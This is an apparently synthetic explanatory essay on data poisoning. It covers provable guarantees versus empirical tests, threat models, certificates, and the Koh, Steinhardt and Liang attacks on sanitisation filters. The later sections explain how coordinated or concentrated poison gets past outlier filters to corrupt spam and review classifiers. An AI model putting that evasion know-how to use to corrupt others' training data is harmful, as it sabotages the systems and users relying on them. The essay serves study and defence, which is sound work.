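# Provable security against data poisoning as the standard for judging defences

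## Data poisoning and the call for provable security

In a data poisoning attack, someone corrupts part of the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that the finished system makes mistakes or does what the attacker wants. Any system that learns from material outsiders can supply, such as email, web pages or samples of malicious software, is vulnerable. Researchers have proposed many defences and judge them in two ways. They can test a defence against known attacks, or they can prove a limit on the harm that any attack of a stated kind could do. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, called proof the gold standard. Whether it should be depends on what such proofs cover and how strong a guarantee they give for real models.

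### How an outsider reaches the training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from training data, which are examples labelled with the right answer. Its makers then test it on labelled examples that were not in the training data. The test error is the share it gets wrong, so if it puts 30 of 1,000 test messages in the wrong folder, the test error is 3%. This method assumes that the training data resemble the inputs the classifier will receive later, but an attacker who controls some of the training data can break that assumption.

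*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how an attacker could poison SpamBayes, a popular spam filter of the time. The paper considers an organisation that filters everyone's mail with SpamBayes and retrains it every week or so on the mail it has received. The attacker only has to send the organisation email and needs no access to its computers. If the organisation trains on everything it receives, the attack messages enter the training data. If staff label the training mail by hand, they will correctly label the attack messages as spam, but the words in those messages will still damage the filter when it trains on them.

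SpamBayes gives each word a raw score between 0 and 1:

score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the share of spam training messages that contain the word w, and h(w) is the share of legitimate ones that do. The filter then smooths the scores and combines those of the most indicative words to classify the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and a certain word occurs in 20 legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. If an attacker sends 100 messages containing that word and all are labelled spam, the score rises to 0.83. The same attack on a more common word, one that occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages, raises its score only from 0.01 to 0.17.

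One message can contain many words, so the same 100 messages can do this to the whole language at once. Nelson and colleagues tested this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The team pointed out that the 1% figure makes the attack look slightly more efficient than it was. At 204 messages, the dictionary emails contained about seven times as many words as the entire original training set. A poisoning budget (the amount of training data the attacker may add or change) can therefore be small when counted in messages but large when counted in words.

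Spammers' more familiar trick is to disguise a message so that it gets past a filter that has already been trained. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls such attacks exploratory and attacks on the training data causative. Other writers call them test-time and train-time attacks. The best-known test-time attacks make an image classifier err by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Poisoning instead changes the model, so it can cause errors on unaltered inputs. Koh and colleagues thought poisoning was harder to study, for both attackers and defenders, because its effect depends on the entire training set and not just on the finished model. A common defence against altered inputs is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples, but they saw no equivalent for poisoning.

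### What the attacker is after

An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the overall test error. The dictionary attack is one example, and its effect resembles a denial of service because the victim switches the spam filter off.

A targeted attack aims at particular inputs and leaves the rest alone. A contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the spam folder might send the victim junk mail full of the rival's company and product names. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in a target message could change how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A targeted attack can also get spam past the filter. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends an innocent-looking message made of the same words in another order, so that the filter learns to treat those words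 as signs of legitimate mail.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a bright sticker or a certain type of sunglasses. The attacker adds the trigger to training examples of one class, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. Koh and colleagues classify backdoors as a type of targeted attack.

These differences affect how useful a proof is. A bound on average test error directly limits the damage from an indiscriminate attack. It gives much less assurance to a firm that loses one important email, because a single lost message barely changes the average.

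### From robust statistics to poisoning attacks

The worry that a few bad data points can spoil a calculation is older than machine learning. For example, one extreme value can shift an average by any amount but barely moves the median. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, says the American statistician John Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how badly some standard procedures react to seemingly minor departures from their assumptions. Tukey set this out in a 1960 paper. He worried less about gross errors, which people notice, than about "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", which could still do a good deal of harm. A competent poisoner also looks for changes that are hard to detect but harmful.

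In Huber's own theory, from the same decade, a fraction 1−ε of the observations follow the distribution the statistician has assumed, and the remaining fraction ε follow some other, unknown distribution. The goal of robust estimation is to find estimates that stay close to the truth despite this contamination. The model doesn't include an adversary, but a bound that holds for every contaminating distribution also holds for one that an adversary picks. It may not hold if the adversary sees the clean data first.

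The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples in 1984 and added malicious errors to it a year later. In 1993, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, worked out much of the theory. In this model, each time the learner asks for an example, it receives a genuine one with probability 1−ε. With probability ε, it receives whatever an adversary chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the right answers and the internal state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li had in mind faulty teachers and unreliable transmission lines as well as malice, and assuming the worst meant they didn't have to guess what form the errors would take.

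Under this model, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, no learner can guarantee an error rate of e on any nontrivial learning problem once ε reaches e/(1+e), however many examples it gets. An adversary who supplies a fraction ε of the examples can therefore keep the learner from guaranteeing an error of ε/(1−ε) or less, which is about 3.1% when ε = 3%. Theorists still work on the model. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare its adversary with a stronger one, who also chooses which examples to corrupt instead of getting a random subset of them.

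Security researchers developed these attacks, and the SpamBayes work was among the earliest. Then Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, turned the search for a damaging example into an optimisation problem. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find. Their attacker copies an example, flips its label, and uses the machine's equations to find the small change to the example that would most increase the classifier's error. The attacker makes that change, retrains the classifier, and repeats the process until the error stops rising. On handwritten digits, with a hundred training images, one such image could raise the error severalfold, and it did more damage than a simple mislabelled image. During one attack, a 7 labelled "1" gradually straightened at the foot until it looked rather like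 a 1.

By the mid-2010s, researchers had attacks that worked on ordinary classifiers and a body of theory about learning from corrupted data. The theory was hard to use because many classical robust estimators either lose accuracy as the number of features grows or take an impractical amount of computation. Kane's *Graduate Text in Algorithmic Aspects of Robust Statistics* dates the first efficient algorithms for basic high-dimensional problems to two independent works of 2016. The two theses of 2018 grew out of that work.

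### The gold-standard claim

Koh and colleagues devote most of their 2018 paper to three attacks that got past a range of common data sanitization defences, which remove anomalous-looking points before training. The same defences had stopped every earlier attack the researchers tried. In the closing discussion, they say they expect better filters to defeat their attacks, but that new attacks might well defeat those filters. They then discuss ways a defender might escape this cycle.

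The authors doubt that better outlier detectors would be enough, even if they used generative models that had learned what realistic data look like. For many natural distributions, even a perfect model of the clean data would not stop an attacker from skewing its averages, because each poisoned point can look plausible by itself while all of them shift the averages in the same direction.

Another possible defence is to train several models on different subsets of the data and hope that some subsets are fairly clean. Koh and colleagues object that such methods generally assume poisoned points fit the model badly, which a careful attacker can avoid, and that training many models takes a lot of computation. This judgement has held up less well than their others, since later researchers used subsets and voting to produce certificates.

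The discussion of loss functions contains a small guarantee. Suppose a learner could pick the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Of 1,000 training examples, 30 are poisoned, and the best available classifier gets 29 of the 970 clean ones wrong. At worst it also gets all 30 poisoned ones wrong, for a total of 59 mistakes. The attacker may make the learner pick a different classifier, but only one that makes at most 59 mistakes in total, and therefore at most 59 on the clean examples. The attack therefore adds at most 30 mistakes on the 970 clean examples, or 3.1 percentage points. In general the limit is ε/(1−ε), the same expression as the floor in the malicious-error model.

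This bound covers every attack with that budget, including ones nobody has thought of. However, it limits mistakes on the clean training examples, not the test error, and theorists have shown that finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in general, even approximately. Practitioners instead minimise a more tractable penalty that keeps growing the further an example falls on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme points can outweigh many ordinary ones. Capping the penalty would reduce their influence, but it makes the optimisation harder, and an attacker could try to trap the learner in a poor solution.

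The remaining defences are estimators with proofs of robustness under suitable assumptions about the clean data. The authors write, "We view provable security under a well-defined threat model as the gold standard". A threat model states explicitly what the attacker knows, wants and may do. For overviews, they refer the reader to two doctoral theses. *Principled Approaches to Robust Machine Learning and Beyond* (Li, 2018) presents efficient algorithms for estimation when an adversary has added a small number of points, and *Robust learning* (Steinhardt, 2018) gives a criterion for when learning from corrupted data is possible.

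The sentence states a view in the closing discussion of a paper whose main results are attacks, and the wording is still "We view" in the version that the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2021. The paper does not prove that a defence with a guarantee will serve its users better than one without. Its experiments do support the claim that passing tests against old attacks can mislead. The call for provable security is a judgement about where research should go, and it comes from people with a stake in the programme, since Steinhardt wrote one of the two theses and Liang supervised it. They did not think proof made testing unnecessary, and in the same paper they suggest attacking a new robust algorithm, which Li and Steinhardt had both helped to design, in order to vet it better.

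On a research page from the end of his doctorate at Stanford, Steinhardt asks how to build learning systems that are provably secure against every attack "under a meaningful and well-defined threat model", not just against known attacks. The gold-standard sentence doesn't say that the threat model must be meaningful. A well-defined threat model can still describe an unrealistic attacker, such as one who can add only ten messages to a mailbox that accepts mail from anyone. A proof of security against that attacker would be correct, but it wouldn't stop a dictionary attack that sent more messages.

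## What a guarantee under a stated threat model says

A threat model specifies how an attacker may change the clean data, which determines the set of datasets the attacker can produce. A guarantee is a proof about every dataset in that set. To judge what a guarantee is worth, a defender first has to look at which datasets the set includes.

### The parts of a threat model

The attacker's goal determines what counts as harm. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses this goal as a score, calculated from the trained model, that the attacker tries to maximise. For an indiscriminate attack, the score can be the number of errors on a test set. For a targeted attack, it is the number of chosen inputs that get the output the attacker wants. In a backdoor attack, the attacker may also add the trigger to those inputs.

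Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the clean training data, the defender's training procedure and the test set. Real attackers may know less, but a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against less informed ones. Assuming that the attacker knows the test set is more realistic than it looks. Someone who wants a fake-news detector to pass every story from one website knows exactly which inputs matter, while the defender doesn't know which website it is.

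The poisoning budget can be a number of examples or a fraction, and the fraction can be taken of either the clean data or the whole dataset. Koh and colleagues use the clean data, so 30 points added to 1,000 clean ones are 3%. Li uses the whole dataset, so the same 30 points are 2.9%. The choice between a count and a fraction matters much more. A guarantee against 30 poisoned examples covers 3% of a dataset of 1,000 but only 0.003% of a dataset of a million. A count suits an attacker who has to pay for each example, and a fraction suits one who controls a share of the contributors.

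The guarantee also depends on whether the attacker may add, delete or replace examples. A spammer can normally only add, whereas someone who can edit a shared database can do all three. One replacement is a deletion plus an addition, so a proof that covers any mix of 60 additions and deletions also covers 30 replacements. Some threat models let the attacker substitute anything, while others require each altered example to stay close to the original or keep its label.

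Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, put several of these choices into one notation. Their attacker starts from a training set and a test input, and has a budget of four numbers, the threat vector:

ρ = (m, f, l, t)

The attacker may alter m training examples. In each of them, the features (the numbers that describe the input, such as the brightness of each pixel) may move by a distance of at most f, and the label by at most l. The test input may move by at most t. Suppose that pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and that the label distance is 0 for an unchanged label and 1 for any other. Then (600, 1, 0, 1) describes an attacker who can alter 600 training images and the test image, each by a distance of 1, without touching any label. With ordinary straight-line distance, that is enough to turn one black pixel white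 or to change 100 pixels by a tenth each. Other choices of the four numbers describe other familiar attacks:

| Attack | Threat vector |
|---|---|
| Flipping labels | (m, 0, 1, 0) |
| Small changes to training inputs, with labels intact | (m, f, 0, 0) |
| Replacing examples with anything | (m, ∞, 1, 0) |
| Backdoor that leaves labels intact | (m, f, 0, t) |
| Altering only the test input | (0, 0, 0, t) |

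For a given ρ, the attacker can reach every pair of training set and test input that respects all four limits. This attacker cannot insert or delete examples, so the size of the training set is fixed. If the dictionary attack on SpamBayes enlarges the training set, no choice of limits covers it. A suitable choice does cover it if the organisation always trains on the same number of messages, so that each attack message replaces another one.

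Most earlier poisoning certificates give a single number, such as how many examples the attacker may alter. Rose and Oprea prefer to map the whole region of threat vectors under which a prediction stays the same, because a prediction can tolerate more of one kind of change when another is more tightly limited.

### When the clean data are a random sample

The threat model starts from a fixed dataset. Statisticians usually treat the clean data as a random sample from a population, in which case it matters when the attacker acts. Huber's attacker chooses a distribution for the bad points before the data are drawn, so the good observations remain an ordinary random sample.

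The strongest adversary in Li's thesis inspects all n clean points and then changes any fraction ε of them to anything. Because this adversary, unlike Huber's, can choose which clean points to replace, the remaining ones are no longer a random sample. For example, removing the largest 3% of values from a big normally distributed sample lowers its average by about 0.07 standard deviations, even though every remaining value is genuine.

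Li also defines two intermediate attackers. One sees the clean points but can only add to them. The other changes the population distribution before anyone draws the sample, by moving up to a fraction ε of its probability. A defence against the strongest adversary also works against this second attacker if it can tolerate slightly more than a fraction ε of bad points, since a random sample can contain a few more of them than expected. All the algorithms in the thesis are designed to withstand the strongest adversary.

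The difference between these attackers affects whether a defender gains anything by keeping the data secret. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that the gain is limited. If an algorithm succeeds with n examples when the attacker must commit before seeing the sample, a defender can protect it against an attacker who sees everything by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on n examples picked from it at random. The attacker can study the larger sample but can't tell which examples the algorithm will use.

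In the general theorem, the larger sample the method needs grows with the fourth power of n, so an algorithm that needs 1,000 examples might need something like a trillion. Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose a population is spread evenly over an unknown subset of N possible values, and the task is to estimate the size of that subset. Blanc and Valiant show that this takes roughly √N examples against an attacker who deletes examples without seeing the sample, and roughly N against one who sees it first. So with a dataset of fixed size, keeping the sample secret can still make a real difference.

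### Limits on time and on the shape of the poison

Limiting the number of poisoned examples makes little sense when an attacker can easily add more, whether by posting more poison on the web or by posing as many users. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) limit the attacker's time instead. Their attacker may insert and delete any number of examples but can't give them dates outside the period of the attack. They limit either the attack's earliness, which runs from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, or its duration, which runs from the first poisoned example to the last. If the poison dates from March through May and collection ends in August, the earliness is six months and the duration is three.

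They also offer a simple defence with a proof. In its most basic version, the defender trains a separate model on each month's data and lets the five latest models vote. An attack that began this month can affect only the newest model, however many examples it includes. If four models vote "politics" and one votes "travel", changing one vote still leaves politics ahead by three to two, so the attack can't change the answer. An attacker who started a month earlier could change two votes, which might be enough to change the answer.

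Wang and Feizi built a test of temporal robustness from 191,939 dated news headlines. A contributor to a news site might be able to submit a poisoned headline but not choose its publication date. The guarantee fails if the attacker can backdate material, and it gives no protection against an attacker who has been posting since data collection began.

Another way to weaken the attacker is to restrict what the bad points look like. In Huber's model, more data cannot remove all the error, because the proportion of bad points stays the same. As Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, an attacker can take two populations with slightly different averages and contaminate each so that the resulting distributions are identical. For normal distributions and ε = 3%, the averages can be nearly 0.08 standard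 deviations apart. No estimator can tell the two cases apart, so none can guarantee an error of less than half that distance.

The same paper studies a weaker attacker, who uses mean-shift contamination. The attacker chooses a centre for each bad point, and the point is then drawn at random around that centre, with the same spread as the clean data. Because every point has the same kind of random spread, a statistician with enough data can remove its effect mathematically and recover the pattern of centres. The true centre can be identified because more than half of the points share it. The error can then be made as small as desired, but the amount of data required grows exponentially with 1/e², where e is the target error, so halving the error raises the required sample size to roughly its fourth power.

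How much data this takes depends on the shape of the clean distribution. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) treats a similar attacker and finds that its method needs far less data when the clean points follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than the normal curve. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data is needed for general distributions. For points spread evenly over an interval, the sample only needs to grow in proportion to 1/e. For some other distributions, no amount of data brings the error below a certain level.

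The mean-shift model describes badly calibrated instruments reasonably well, because their readings have the usual noise around the wrong value. A poisoner who writes each example has no reason to add the noise the model assumes, and the proof doesn't cover attacks without it.

### For every attack

Write T(D) for the datasets the attacker can reach from the clean dataset D, M for the training procedure, and J for the harm that the resulting model does. A guarantee is then a statement of this form:

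J(M(D′)) ≤ b for every D′ in T(D)

The defender chooses M first, and the bound b must hold for whatever dataset the attacker picks afterwards. Reversing the order gives a much weaker claim, that for every attack some defence limits the harm to b. This weaker claim could be true even in the cycle of new filters and new attacks that Koh and colleagues feared, but the defender would have to know which attack was coming to choose the right defence.

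Testing covers only the members of T(D) that somebody has tried, and T(D) is usually far too large to search in full. With two classes and 100 training examples, an attacker who can flip up to five labels can reach about 79 million different training sets. If the attacker can flip up to six, the number rises to 1.27 billion.

A guarantee for every dataset in T(D) covers the one a fully informed attacker would choose, so what the attacker knows usually does not matter. It does matter when something random happens after the attack, such as the random selection of examples in Blanc and Valiant's method, or when the clean data are themselves random. For random clean data, the usual statistical guarantee is that, with high probability over the draw of the clean sample, the bound holds for every attack on that sample.

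### Four forms of guarantee

Guarantees differ in what J measures and in how tightly b limits it. A certifier, a method that produces certificates, is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. An unsound certifier gives no guarantee. An incomplete one can be useful, but its failure to certify a model doesn't show that the model is vulnerable.

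**A bound on estimation error** limits the distance between an estimate and the true value for the clean population. One of Li's theorems bounds the error in the mean by O(√ε) when the clean data have bounded variance in every direction. Such a theorem covers any dataset that meets its assumptions, but the O hides a constant. If ε = 3%, √ε is about 0.17, so with variance of at most 1 in every direction, the error could be up to 0.17 standard deviations if the constant is 1, or 1.7 if it is 10. The theorem also requires ε to be "sufficiently small", and Li does not try to find the largest value that works.

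The assumption about variance is also hard to check, because the defender can't examine the clean data separately from the poison. Completeness doesn't apply to a theorem of this kind. The equivalent test is whether any other estimator could do better, and under these assumptions none can by more than a constant factor.

**An upper bound on test loss** is calculated for one dataset and one defence, and it holds whichever points the attacker adds. The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise. With the usual penalty for support vector machines, the average loss is never smaller than the error rate, so a bound of 0.1 guarantees an error rate of at most 10%. A bound of 1 or more is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

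Koh and colleagues describe a method of this kind that they had published in 2017. It certified two simple filters on two image datasets but could not certify them on the Enron emails or on IMDB film reviews. Their later attacks did serious damage on both text datasets, so the missing certificates there reflected a real weakness. A bound of this type has no hidden constant, but it depends on the clean training examples being representative of the test inputs.

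**A proof that a prediction cannot change** applies to one input at a time. Rose and Oprea call a prediction robust if it stays the same for every training set and test input that the threat vector allows. This definition needs no assumption about the population from which the clean data were drawn. Such a proof can still have a small chance of being wrong. Their method trains up to 10,000 models from a very large collection to estimate how the whole collection would vote, with a 0.1% risk of error in the estimate.

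Certified accuracy is the share of inputs in a labelled test set that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions no attack within the budget can change. Accuracy under attack can't fall below this figure, but it may stay well above it, because a single attack may not be able to flip every uncertified prediction. For example, if flipping each of two predictions takes a different set of 30 poisoned examples, neither prediction is certified against 30 examples, but no single attack of that size can flip both.

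**An exact worst case** is the greatest harm that any dataset in T(D) can do. Sosnin and colleagues calculate it for small linear models, together with the poisoned dataset that causes it. That dataset proves that the bound can't be any lower, so the method is complete as well as sound. In every setting they tried, existing incomplete certifiers gave a certified accuracy of 0%. This bound is vacuous because it is true of any model, so it was not evidence that these models were defenceless.

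Finding the exact worst case takes a lot of computation. On a dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only if the attacker could flip at most five labels. The calculation also assumes a fixed random seed, the number that determines the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. A defender can make that assumption true by fixing the seed, but can't make an assumption about the clean population true. Retraining with another seed requires a new certificate.

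No form of guarantee can prove that the real attacker stays within the budget. A company may know how many of its training messages came from outside, which is a safe upper limit for an attacker who can only send email. But that number will usually be much larger than any budget for which a useful guarantee is available.

### When the data may already be poisoned

Defenders seldom have a dataset they know to be clean, so they calculate a certificate from data that may already contain poison. Wang and Feizi point out that the certificate is still informative if the threat model also allows the attacker's changes in reverse. Suppose an attacker turned the clean dataset D into D′ by replacing 30 examples. Replacing the same 30 examples again would turn D′ back into D. If a certificate shows that no 30 replacements in D′ can change a prediction, then a model trained on D would have made the same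 prediction.

If the attacker can only add examples, a certificate for the poisoned dataset must cover deletions, because getting back to the clean dataset would mean deleting the added examples. A proof that covers only additions to the data in hand protects against future poison but not against poison already there.

A prediction that poisoning can't change can still be wrong. A spam filter that ignores its training data and passes every message is immune to poisoning but lets in all the spam. Its predictions are robust under Rose and Oprea's definition. Wang and Feizi's definition also requires a prediction to match the true label, but nobody knows the true label of a new message when it arrives. A certificate for that message can show only that poison within the budget did not decide the outcome. To find out how often the certified predictions are right, the defender needs a labelled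 test set that the attacker hasn't touched.

### A strong guarantee that is hard to use

The small guarantee in Koh and colleagues' discussion of loss functions does well on most of these tests. It requires no assumption about the population and has no unspecified constant. It applies to a learner that minimises the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer.

Suppose there are n clean examples and the attacker adds εn poisoned ones. Let A be the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the clean data, and call that number k. Let B be the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the combined data, which is the one the learner picks. Then:

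mistakes of B on the clean data
≤ mistakes of B on the combined data
≤ mistakes of A on the combined data
≤ k + εn

The last step allows for A getting every poisoned example wrong. Dividing by n gives B an error rate on the clean data of at most k/n + ε. With 1,000 clean examples, 30 poisoned ones and k = 30, B makes at most 60 mistakes on the clean data, or 6% instead of 3%. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data therefore adds at most 3 percentage points to the error rate. If the poison is instead 3% of the whole dataset, it adds at most 3.1 points.

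The limit depends on what the attacker may do. If the attacker replaces 30 of the 1,000 examples instead of adding 30, the limit doubles to 6 points, because the learner's classifier may again make up to 30 extra mistakes on the clean examples that remain and may also be wrong about all 30 that the attacker removed.

A better analysis could not lower the 3-point limit much. Suppose the learner has only two classifiers to choose from, and they make 30 and 59 mistakes on the clean data. The attacker finds an input on which they disagree and adds 30 copies of it, labelled so that the worse classifier is right. The better classifier now makes 60 mistakes and the worse one still makes 59, so the learner picks the worse one, whose error on the clean data is 2.9 points higher.

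To use this guarantee, the defender has to find the classifier with the fewest mistakes. That is hard even for halfspaces, the simplest common type of classifier, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Finding the best halfspace for arbitrary data has been known to be NP-hard since 1978, which means that an efficient method would also solve a huge range of other problems that have no known efficient solution. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) recounts this result and proves a stronger one. Even if some halfspace fits all but a small fraction of the examples, finding one that does noticeably better than guessing is NP-hard, and allowing curved boundaries of any fixed degree doesn't help.

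Exact algorithms exist for data with few features. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) gives one whose running time grows as N^(D+1) for N examples with D features. For 1,000 examples, that is on the order of a billion steps with two features and 10^33 with ten. A spam filter may have tens of thousands of features.

Settling for an approximate answer weakens the guarantee. If the algorithm may make twice the minimum number of mistakes on the combined data, the limit in the example rises from 60 mistakes to 120, or 12% of the clean data. For arbitrary data, the known factors are far worse than two. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), the best efficient algorithms then known had a factor roughly equal to the number of features, and they beat guessing only when the best halfspace had an error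 rate below about one divided by that number. For 1,000 features this threshold is about 0.1%, and an attacker with a 3% budget can push the error on the combined data well above it.

These NP-hardness results apply only to learners restricted to particular types of classifier, such as halfspaces. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) shows that the task is also hard for learners that can return any kind of classifier, assuming that certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions have no efficient solution. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions.

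Koh and colleagues thought such results might not apply in practice, since real data may be easier than the worst case. That possibility is less reassuring when an attacker writes part of the data and can try to make the problem harder.

Assumptions about the inputs make the task easier. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) lists many efficient algorithms for data from particular distributions. But getting very close to the best error rate takes a lot of computation even when the inputs are normally distributed. Tiegel found that getting within g of that rate takes time equal to the number of features raised to a power that grows almost as fast as 1/g², so halving g nearly quadruples the exponent.

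Much of this work also assumes that the attacker changes only the labels. An attacker who adds examples with inputs they chose breaks the assumption that the inputs follow the given distribution. Koh and colleagues cite several robust classification algorithms that avoid the worst effects of high dimension, but these algorithms need strong assumptions about how the clean data are distributed.

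## Defences judged by tests against known attacks

Most defences against poisoning have no proof of security. The evidence for these empirical defences is that they withstood the attacks they were tested against. Data sanitization is a useful case for judging that evidence because it passed one round of tests and then failed another.

### Five ways to spot an outlier

Sanitization is based on the idea that a harmful example ought to look unusual, since one that closely resembles the clean data should not change a model much. A filter first summarises the training data, poison included, because the defender can't tell which examples are clean. It then scores each example by how badly it fits the summary and discards the worst-scoring few per cent of each class. The defender trains the model on the rest.

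Koh and colleagues tested five filters, which calculate the score in different ways:

- The L2 filter takes the straight-line distance from the example to the average of its class.
- The slab filter takes the distance from the same average, but only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and discards the examples that this model fits worst.
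- The SVD filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and discards examples that lie far outside them. (The spectral filters in Li's thesis instead discard examples that lie far out along such a direction.)
- The nearest-neighbour filter takes the distance to the fifth-closest example.

### How coordinated poison gets through

All five filters score examples one at a time, while an attacker can plan the poisoned examples together. A single strange email is far from its neighbours, but if an attacker adds six nearly identical ones, each has five close neighbours and gets a normal score from the nearest-neighbour filter. The loss filter has a similar weakness. Training may leave one odd example badly fitted, but fitting a whole cluster reduces the total loss much more, so the model tends to fit the cluster and its examples no longer have a high loss. A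 large enough cluster can also create one of the main directions of variation, which the SVD filter treats as normal.

Clustering poisoned examples together doesn't get them past the L2 and slab filters, because these filters rely on class averages, which a few per cent of poison can hardly move. But this stability also makes the filters predictable, so an attacker who knows the clean data can work out roughly where the cut-off will fall and keep every poisoned example inside it.

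When the data has many features, a poisoned example can be far from the average in one of them and still pass the L2 filter. Suppose the clean examples have 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean example is then about 10 units from the average, because many small deviations add up. A poisoned example that is exactly average in 99 features and 10 units out in the last one is about as far away, so the L2 filter keeps it. Adding 3% of such examples moves the average of that feature by about 0.3 standard deviations. The slab filter would remove them if the feature lay along the line between the classes, but it ignores every direction at right angles to that line.

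An attacker can keep the poison in a few places and lose little of its effect. Koh and colleagues proved this for two common types of two-class linear classifier, support vector machines and logistic regression. They assumed that the filter's limits are fixed and that the region it allows for each class is convex, meaning that it has no holes or dents. Under these conditions, an attacker who can produce a faulty classifier with many different poisoned examples can also produce it with copies of just two, one from each class. Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, since near-copies have almost the same effect.

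### Results on spam and film reviews

The main experiments used linear support vector machines on two collections of text. One, the Enron set, has 4,137 training emails, so an attacker limited to adding 3% could add about 124 poisoned emails. Each filter discarded 5% of each class, or more than 200 emails in total, enough to have removed all the poison. The researchers designed each attack to get past all five filters. They then ran the filters separately and scored the attack by its result against whichever filter did best.

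On Enron, the strongest attack raised the test error from 3% to 24%, or from about 30 mistakes to about 245 in 1,035 test emails. On the IMDB film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. The 3-point limit for a learner that makes the fewest possible training mistakes doesn't apply here, because a support vector machine minimises a different penalty.

The three attacks differ in how they search for damaging examples. The influence attack improves its examples step by step. In the min-max attack and the KKT attack (named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions in optimisation theory), the attacker first chooses a faulty classifier for the defender to end up with, which makes the search much faster. The table gives their results on Enron.

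| Attack | Test error, test set known | Test error, test set unknown | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | nearly 5 hours |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

The unknown-test-set column better represents an attacker who only wants to make the filter generally unreliable, because such an attacker has no particular emails in mind and would have to optimise against the training data. The damage in this column is smaller but still at least three times the clean error rate.

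Attacks that took less account of the filters did much worse. An older version of the min-max attack reached only 10% error on Enron against the loss filter, even with some of the researchers' improvements. The basic influence attack, which aimed to evade only the L2 and slab filters, reached at most 11% because the loss and SVD filters caught many of its scattered examples. An attack that could only flip labels raised the error by about 2 percentage points. The paper describes the earlier attacks as defeated, and their error was well below 24%, but 10% is still more than three times the error without poison.

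### Where the filters held up

The loss filter did much better when the attacker misjudged how the defender would train. In one test, the defender made a single pass through the data instead of finding the exact optimum. In another, the defender used logistic regression while the attacker had prepared for a support vector machine. All three attacks still worked against the other four filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage. Its scores depend on the model the defender trains, so an attacker who guesses the model wrongly also misjudges the filter's cut-off. Koh and colleagues advised attackers to allow a wider safety margin for this filter, and it is unclear how well the filter would work against an attack that did this.

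Regularization, another common precaution, penalises extreme parameter values, which normally limits the influence of any single example. In attacks on the L2 filter, however, stronger regularization generally increased the model's error, because the model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data, and it fit the clean data less well.

Two image datasets were much harder to attack. On MNIST-1-7, where the task is to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the influence attack had no appreciable effect with 3% poison. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish pictures, it raised the error from 1% to 8%. The same researchers had certified the L2 and slab filters on these datasets in 2017, so here the tests and the proofs agree. But the protection depends on the amount of poison. With 30% poison, an attack from the 2017 work had raised the error on MNIST-1-7 by 39 points by moving the class averages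 that the slab filter relies on.

The filters may have contributed little to these results. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the best available attacks on support vector machines with no filter. With 3% poison, the error rose by less than 4 points on MNIST-1-7, about 9 on Dogfish and more than 30 on Enron. The increase generally depended far more on the dataset than on which attack was used.

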